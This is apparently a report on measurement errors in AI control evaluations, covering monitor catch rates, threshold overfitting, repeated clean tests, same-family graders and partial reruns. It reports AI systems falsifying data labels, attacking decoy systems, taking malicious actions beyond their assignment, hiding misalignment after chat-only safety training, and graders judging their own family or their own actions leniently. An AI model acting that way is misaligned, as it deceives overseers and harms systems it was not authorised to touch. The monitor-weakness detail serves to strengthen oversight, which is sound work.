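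| OLMo 3 variant | Benchmark | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | SORRY-Bench | 39.0% | 3.0% | 3.9% |
| Instruct | AILuminate | 35.4% | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| Think | SORRY-Bench | 39.0% | 8.9% | 7.6% |
| Think | AILuminate | 35.4% | 13.8% | 15.3% |

A tester who stopped after supervised fine-tuning would have reported less than half the Instruct model's final rate of unsafe answers on AILuminate. The same shortcut would have slightly overstated the Think model's final rate on SORRY-Bench. Safety can therefore change late in training, but these results don't show how much a catch rate would change, because they only measure unsafe answers.

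Outside testers often have to work with early versions of a model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) states that outside evaluators tested the model's refusal policy on an early snapshot, while the card's results are for the final checkpoint unless otherwise stated.

The final model can also behave differently when staff change its settings. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the model's answers grew steadily worse as the harmful share rose, but with reasoning on, it answered much like a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. In four Qwen3 models, however, Latif and colleagues found that switching reasoning on raised the rate of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points.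 The company can't assume that one setting is safer, so it has to test every setting it plans to use.

When the team reruns the attack tasks on the final model, it can also calculate the share of outcomes that differ from the checkpoint's, which *RADE* (2026) proposes as a simple measure of drift. Some outcomes will differ by chance, so the team also needs to compare two runs of the same model, which Kaplan calls a null test. Suppose the outcome changes in 12 of 100 attack tasks between two runs of the checkpoint, and in 30 between the checkpoint and the final model. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference, so the team should read the changed cases before relying on the old result.

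### Choosing the threshold and measuring the catch rate on the same attacks

A team can avoid preparing a second set of attacks by tuning the monitor and measuring its catch rate on the same set. The reported rate will usually be too high, because the setting that scores best on those attacks often does so partly by chance.

Suppose the company tries ten settings, each with a true catch rate of 80%, on 50 attacks. The standard error of each result is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50), or 5.7 percentage points. The highest of ten independent results from a normal curve lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the expected excess is

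*1.54 × 5.7 = 8.7 points*

An exact calculation with whole numbers of attacks gives an overestimate of 8.3 points. On average, the company would therefore report about 88% for a setting that really catches 80%. With 200 attacks, the overestimate would be about four points.

The excess is smaller when the settings tend to catch and miss the same attacks, which is likely if they all face the same 50. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, it falls to about six points. It also falls when some settings really are better. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that, for a fresh set of tests, comes to

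*excess = (1 − h²) × σ × κ*

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured results, κ is 1.54 for ten settings, and h² is the share of the variation that reflects real differences. In the example h² is zero. If half the variation were real, σ would be 8 points and the excess would be about 6 points.

Public rankings of AI models have the same problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the top scores on 14 benchmarks were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points, slightly more than the 0.8 points by which the typical new record in 2025 beat the previous one.

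A closer parallel to choosing a suspicion threshold comes from medicine. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* examines the error that results when researchers use the same people to choose a questionnaire's cutoff score and to measure its accuracy. They overstated the share of depressed people that the questionnaire detects by an average of 6.4 percentage points with 100 participants and 1.8 with 1,000. The argument that control evaluations are prone to the same error is statistical, and these results support it indirectly.

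The company can keep the chosen setting fixed and test it on 50 new attacks. If it has no time to prepare them, it can choose the setting on 25 of the original attacks and test it on the other 25. Splitting the attacks removes the upward bias but raises the standard error to eight points. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a more stable version of this method, in which they freeze a shortlist of settings, split a separate set of test items many times, and average the results. In their experiments, reporting the winning setting's original score could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

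### Stopping at the first clean result

A short test without a single successful attack looks like a pass, but it can easily miss a rare failure. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, according to OpenAI. The chance that a test of 100 runs would have found nothing is

*(1 − 0.0017)¹⁰⁰ = 0.84*

An agent that did 10,000 such tasks a day would still falsify labels about 17 times a day. A hundred runs were enough to reveal the problem in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which falsified labels in 36 of them. As models improve, a test of the same size becomes more likely to show no misbehavior even though some risk remains. Apollo measured how often the model misbehaved by default, but the same arithmetic applies to successful attacks.

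The error grows if the team repeats a failed test until it passes. Suppose attacks succeed just over 1% of the time, so that a test of 300 trials comes out clean about 5% of the time. After each failed test, the team adjusts something that turns out to make no difference and tries again. The chance of at least one clean test in ten is

*1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40*

The company would then have a 40% chance of being able to falsely report a success rate below 1%. Counting every test, including the failed ones, requires no extra testing and would reveal the problem, since ten tests would produce about 30 successful attacks in 3,000 trials.

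### Using a grader from the same model family

An AI grader saves people from reading every transcript to decide whether an attack worked. If the grader is lenient towards models from its own family, it will record some successful attacks as failures. Suppose 84 of 300 attacks succeed and the grader misses a fifth of them. It counts only 67 successes, so the company reports a catch rate of 78% instead of 72%.

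Studies differ on how common such leniency is. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four families compared pairs of answers. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the other judges. The effect remained after accounting for human opinions of the answers. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own family.

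The way a company presents an action to the grader may also affect the grader's judgment. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models can judge an action more leniently when the conversation presents it as their own. Tests on fixed examples may not reveal this bias.

Graders also count some failed attacks as successes. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) had a panel of five models from different companies recheck attacks that a single scorer had counted as successes. The panel rejected 6% to 85% of them, depending on the model and the type of attack.

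A biased grader can still be useful for comparing two models. Kaplan points out that a grader's biases cancel if they are the same before and after a change, unless the change falls within the grader's blind spots. The biases still affect the result when the company compares a catch rate with a fixed requirement such as 65%.

People can check the grader by rereading a random sample of the attacks it recorded as failures, without knowing which model made them. In the example, 17 of those 233 attacks really succeeded. A sample of 60 would contain about four of them, and the chance of finding none is about 1%. Rereading 60 attacks at 20 minutes each takes 20 hours.

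### Repairing a failure, then retesting only that failure

When the red team gets an attack past the protocol, the quickest response is to fix the weakness and run the same attack again. A pass shows only that the fix works on that attack. Similar attacks may still work, and the fix may have weakened something else.

Suppose a repair raises the share of attacks that the coding agent's monitor flags from 80% to 87%. The catch rate should then rise from 72% to 78%. But the repaired monitor also flags 600 harmless tasks a day, 100 more than reviewers can read. If they choose at random, the catch rate becomes

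*0.87 flagged × 0.83 reviewed × 0.90 recognised = 0.65*

The repair made the protocol worse even though the retest succeeded, because the repaired monitor flags more harmless work. Running it on one saved day of harmless work would have revealed the extra flags without any new attacks.

A model can also appear fixed when it has stopped misbehaving only in the setting its developer tests. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on its training tasks and became misaligned in other ways. Further safety training on chat prompts made its chat answers look aligned, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

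After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI concluded from retrospective testing that the safeguards then on its released products would have prevented the incident. That result covers only one known sequence of events, which suggests how narrow a retest can be. OpenAI also built a test with decoy systems that the models were not supposed to attack. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys 55.4% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

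UK AISI tested Astra on related behaviour in simulated security exercises. When the instructions didn't say whether internet use was allowed, Astra took malicious actions outside its assignment in 60 of 499 samples, or 12%. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet use, Astra took such actions in 2 of 500. Astra often wrote that the exercise might be a simulation, so its behaviour in real systems could differ. OpenAI cautions that the clean decoy result is limited evidence about other tasks.

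*RADE* recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of old cases and a fresh set of different ones. For the coding agent, the old set would include the repaired failure, and the fresh set could be 20 or 30 attacks of other kinds.

### When a rough estimate is good enough

If the company is already using the model, harm can occur while it waits for a full rerun. A rough catch rate after ten days might help the company prevent some of the harm that could occur during the 60 days it takes to get a precise one.

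Suppose the protocol catches 30 of 50 new attacks in a quick test. The estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from 46% to 72%. This result can't establish that the protocol meets the 65% requirement, but it is a good reason to cut the agent's permissions immediately. The company could limit the agent to work for which a catch rate of 46% would be acceptable, and wait for the full test before allowing more. The interval accounts only for chance variation, so the company needs an additional margin for any shortcut it took, such as leaving the grader unchecked.

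Replaying old attacks can still show that a protocol is inadequate. If the protocol catches only half of several hundred old attacks, it fails the 65% requirement, because the new model could use those attacks too.

OpenAI similarly acted on incomplete evidence with Astra. The model exceeded the company's warning levels on three of four tests of practical biology skills, but two of those three tests may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI rated Astra's capability "High" as a precaution, while acknowledging that laboratory studies might later change that conclusion. It also restricted Astra's internal use at first, then made the model more widely available to staff as a coding agent.

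This defence works only if the restrictions last as long as the uncertainty. If staff gain wider permissions on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has completed the missing tests, the rough estimate becomes the final one.

### How to report a partial rerun

A report on a partial rerun should first identify the exact model and settings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes versions by month because the July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol were in use at the same time. Readers had less information about GPT-5.4 Pro. According to *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, the system card published alongside Pro covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. The post found no public safety tests of Pro but acknowledged that OpenAI might have tested it internally.

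The report can then give each claim its own verdict. Reynolds suggests marking a claim as supported, defeated or unresolved, and stating the limit of each verdict. For the coding agent, the result might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's account has no right to open customer data | Staff checked the new agent's settings | Supported |
| The monitor flags about 0.5% of harmless tasks | The final model repeated one day's tasks | Supported for that kind of work |
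| The old attacks are hard enough to test the new model's safeguards | The monitor flagged 46 of 50 old attacks but 37 of 50 new ones | Defeated |
| The monitor flags at least 73% of new attacks | 37 of 50, or 74% (95% interval: 60% to 84%) | Unresolved |
| Reviewers recognise 90% of the attacks they read | Result from the previous model | Unresolved |

The report should give no overall catch rate until somebody tests the whole protocol. One shortcut is to pool the attacks and report that the monitor flagged 83 of 100. Another is to multiply the monitor's 74% by the reviewers' old 90% to get a catch rate of 67%, just above the requirement. If the monitor's true rate were 60%, the result would be 54%, and that still assumes the reviewers do as well against the new model.

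If a test finds no change, the report should also state how large a change the test could have missed, as Kaplan recommends. Later corrections need a date and an explanation. For example, OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September. On 9 September, it added the card's warnings about tests with no observed failures and noted the addition in the change log.

The summary for the staff who decide on the agent's use could be as short as this:

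> The catch rate for this model is unknown. The monitor flagged 37 of 50 new attacks, and nobody has retested the reviewers. Until the full test is complete, the agent may do at most 500 tasks a day, reviewers must read all of them, and the agent must have no access to customer data.
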